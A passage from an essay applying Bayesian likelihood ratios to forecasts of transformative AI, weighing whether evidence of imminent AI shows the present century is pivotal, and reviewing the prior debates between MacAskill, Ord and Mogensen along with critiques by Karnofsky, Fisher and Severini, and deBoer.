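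Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is close to the confident view. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that people were living in the time when AI research would become fully automated, and that this would lead to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". He called this a reluctant view, although his company benefits when investors share it. If he is right, it would be strange if AI nearly doubled the speed of research at a leading company and little changed over the following decades.

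But a ratio of 20 requires both that AI research be automated and that automated research quickly overcome the obstacles in hospitals, factories and law. The confident estimate assumes that the view that effects will be slow predicted today's evidence almost as badly as the view that progress will plateau, which is hard to justify while the economic figures still look ordinary. The sceptical estimate errs the other way by assuming that Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicted the events of 2026 as well as the view that machine intelligence is imminent, despite what they wrote about self-improvement in 2025.

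The middle estimate is the easiest to defend, but it is less precise than it looks. A ratio of 3 would mean that the evidence had a probability of about 0.5 if effects are slow, and a ratio of 10 would mean a probability of about 0.14. Informed people could reasonably choose any ratio from 3 to 10. The best reason to choose one in the upper part of that range is METR's estimate for Anthropic, which outsiders cannot fully check.

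### From imminent AI to a pivotal time

Evidence that transformative AI is imminent is only indirect evidence that the present is pivotal. AI might arrive soon without giving anyone alive now unusual influence, or it might give people influence that they understand too little to use well.

The effect on pivotality is easy to calculate if the evidence bears on it only through imminent AI:

1. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio for imminent AI. Let *a* be the chance that transformative AI is imminent in a pivotal time, and *b* the chance that it is imminent in an ordinary time.
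2. In a pivotal time, the probability of the evidence is *a* times its probability with imminent AI, plus (1 − *a*) times its probability without.
3. In an ordinary time, the same calculation applies with *b* in place of *a*.
4. Dividing the first result by the second, and simplifying, gives the likelihood ratio for pivotality:

(*La* + 1 − *a*)/(*Lb* + 1 − *b*)

Suppose that *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1. With the confident estimate of 20 for *L*, the ratio for pivotality is 18.1/2.9, or about 6. The middle estimate gives 2.8 and the sceptical one gives 1.7. The ratio can never exceed *a*/*b*, which is 9 here, however strong the evidence for imminent AI. Even someone certain that transformative AI was imminent would not know that the time was pivotal, because transformative AI would also be imminent in one ordinary time in ten.

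A very small *b* raises this limit. Suppose civilisation lasts a million centuries and transformative AI first arrives in only one of them. It would then be imminent in almost no ordinary century. If *b* is one in a million, *a*/*b* is 900,000, so in practice only the strength of the evidence limits the ratio. If *L* is 20, the ratio for pivotality is about 18, nearly as high as the ratio for imminent AI.

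But the priors constrain *b*. If *p* is the prior probability that the present is pivotal, the prior probability of imminent AI must equal *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*). With MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000 for the most influential century and a 5% prior for imminent AI, *b* must be almost exactly 5%, because pivotal times are too rare to contribute much. The likelihood ratio is then at most 18, so even certainty about imminent AI would raise the probability that the present is pivotal to only about 1 in 5,600.

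Anyone who holds both priors must therefore believe that a time when transformative AI is imminent would almost never be the most influential one. MacAskill partly accepted this. He wrote that people who find it hard to believe they live at the most influential time have to reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence. But it is odd for a calculation about the number of future centuries to settle how AI would behave. It may be better to conclude that the prior on living at the most influential time is too low.

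### Disputes over the prior

In the comments under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Toby Ord objected that MacAskill's argument depended mostly on his choice of prior. Ord thought the prior should be higher for early centuries, because some events that could make a century pivotal can happen only once. If humanity dies out or its values become permanently fixed, no later century can have the same influence.

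Ord's alternative starts from the simple rules for estimating the chance of an event that has not yet happened. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule gives such an event a chance of about 1 in 2,000 in the next century, and the Jeffreys version gives half that. Ord then argued for measuring history in people instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so he treated the coming century as a twentieth of history so far. That raises the chance to 5% with Laplace's rule or 2.5% with the Jeffreys version.

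MacAskill replied that he felt as if "a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat". He found it extraordinary that one moment should decide almost everything, that the moment should be now, and that hardly anyone else should have noticed. He also had more technical objections:

- Laplace's rule would make the first human 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if billions more were going to live.
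- The answer depends on whether the count starts with the first mammals, the first humans or the industrial revolution.
- The probabilities do not add up to 1. If only three people ever live, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential. The total is 3/4, although one of them has to be.

The third objection shows that the two men gave priors for different claims. Extinction or a permanent fixing of values might never happen, so the probabilities across all centuries can reasonably add up to less than 1. But some century must be the most influential, even if none is very influential. Ord agreed that his rule was wrong for arbitrary superlatives such as "strongest". He wanted to use it only where the size of the future population was very uncertain or an early event would rule out later ones.

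Ord's version also has a serious problem. With Laplace's rule and a count in centuries, it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without a pivotal event. Ord admitted that this reflected poorly on his prior, but didn't think it was enough to reject it. He was more confident of the weaker claim that the prior should fall over time. MacAskill agreed that earlier generations deserved more weight, but thought Ord's version went much too far.

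Mogensen found a different weakness in MacAskill's original calculation, which divided one by the expected length of the future. The correct method is to calculate the chance for each possible future and then average the results. Suppose the future is equally likely to contain 10 people or a million. The expected number is about 500,000, so MacAskill's method gives a person a 1 in 500,000 chance of being the most influential. The correct answer is about 1 in 20, because the chance is 1 in 10 if the future is short and almost zero if it is long.

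With realistic numbers, the difference is a factor of more than ten trillion. MacAskill's 2022 chapter mentions a future of a trillion trillion people, in which the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in a million trillion. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, which alone raises the chance of being among the million most influential to about 1 in 77,000.

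MacAskill answers that he was asking about a different claim, that the present is the most influential time and that an enormous future lies ahead. Nearly all the probability in Mogensen's example comes from futures in which humanity dies out soon. Mogensen thinks this answer changes the subject. People who call the present uniquely important do so largely because they think humanity might not survive it. If we already knew that an enormous future lay ahead, preventing extinction would not be urgent.

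Mogensen has the better argument on this point, because someone deciding whether to spend money now or leave it to successors cannot assume that there will be successors. But his calculation does not show that people alive now can prevent extinction. They might be among the most influential of all present and future people only because so few people will live after them, and still have little power over what happens.

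The choice of prior matters much more than the choice of likelihood ratio. The next table applies the three estimates to several priors, with *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.1. The priors are for slightly different claims, so the results are only roughly comparable.

| Prior that the present is pivotal | Sceptical (ratio 1.7) | Middle (ratio 2.8) | Confident (ratio 6.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill) | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
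| 2.5% (Ord, Jeffreys version) | 4.2% | 6.6% | 14% |
| 5% (Ord, Laplace's rule) | 8.2% | 13% | 25% |

MacAskill's own estimate of 0.1% to 1% is well above the first row. Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to that range requires a likelihood ratio of about 100 to 1,000. He based the increase on general features of the present, such as everyone still living on one planet. That reasoning is as informal as the arguments about AI. If it can support a ratio in the hundreds, an argument's informality is not enough reason to limit its ratio to that of a clinical trial.

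### Who has the burden of proof

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, addressed the same suspicion in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He wrote that the number of centuries had been his biggest reason for hesitating to call this one the most important. He reduced the problem by considering when humanity might launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy. If there is a 10% chance of this happening in the next 100 centuries, each century's chance is about 1 in 1,000. He gave this century a 15% to 30% chance of being the most important, so he still needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180 to 430.

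The burden of proof is far smaller for the claim that AI is coming. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. Davidson's prior for AGI by that date was 8%, and going from 8% to 10% requires a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Karnofsky also drew on Muehlhauser's history of AI predictions, which he thought gave little reason to impose a "massive" burden of proof on careful forecasts. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had produced both reports. Today's evidence easily meets this smaller burden but not the larger one for pivotality, because even a ratio of 20 for imminent AI gives a ratio of at most 20 for pivotality.

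In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) place a heavier burden on people who expect AI to transform society. They argue that the dispute depends less on technical facts than on beliefs about how history works. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and extended the pattern to technology and then to thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

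Fisher and Severini's criticism applies most strongly to people who call the transformation inevitable, as Vinge and Kurzweil did. Someone who gives it a 17% or even a 50% chance of coming soon has much less to prove. But Fisher and Severini are right that technical knowledge cannot settle the matter. Two people could agree about everything today's models can do and still arrive at likelihood ratios of 2 and 20, because they disagree about how quickly societies adopt new technology.

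In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer raises a more personal version of the suspicion. He argues that people should distrust the impulse to believe that they live at the most important time in history. He attributes the excitement about AI to dissatisfaction with modern life and to people's natural tendency to see themselves as the centre of events. He lists earlier movements that expected the world to change completely, including the Xhosa who caused a famine by killing their cattle because a teenage girl had prophesied that this would drive out the British. He also cites the Human Genome Project, which some people expected to end the need for much of medicine.

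DeBoer's list, like Landau-Taylor's list of feared disasters, shows that excitement by itself should have a likelihood ratio close to 1. It is much less relevant to computer-checked proofs or agents that complete a day's work, because none of the earlier movements had anything like them. DeBoer also dismissed language models as a collection of "tricks" that could not reason, but the results of 2026 have made that part of his argument outdated.

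People on both sides can be accused of wishful thinking. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Some people want AI to rescue them from ordinary life and others want ordinary life to continue, but neither wish is evidence about how soon transformative AI will arrive.

DeBoer calls the assumption that tomorrow will be much like today "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make". That is true of any single day, but not necessarily of a long period. If a great change had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each day, a bet against it happening the next day would almost always succeed, but the chance of it happening within twenty years would be about 52%.

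Alexander's reply to deBoer has a similar limitation. His 15% figure for a great invention covers a whole lifetime, while company leaders and the AI Futures Project expect transformative AI within a few years. Someone could accept the 15% and still assign a low prior to transformative AI arriving in the next five years.
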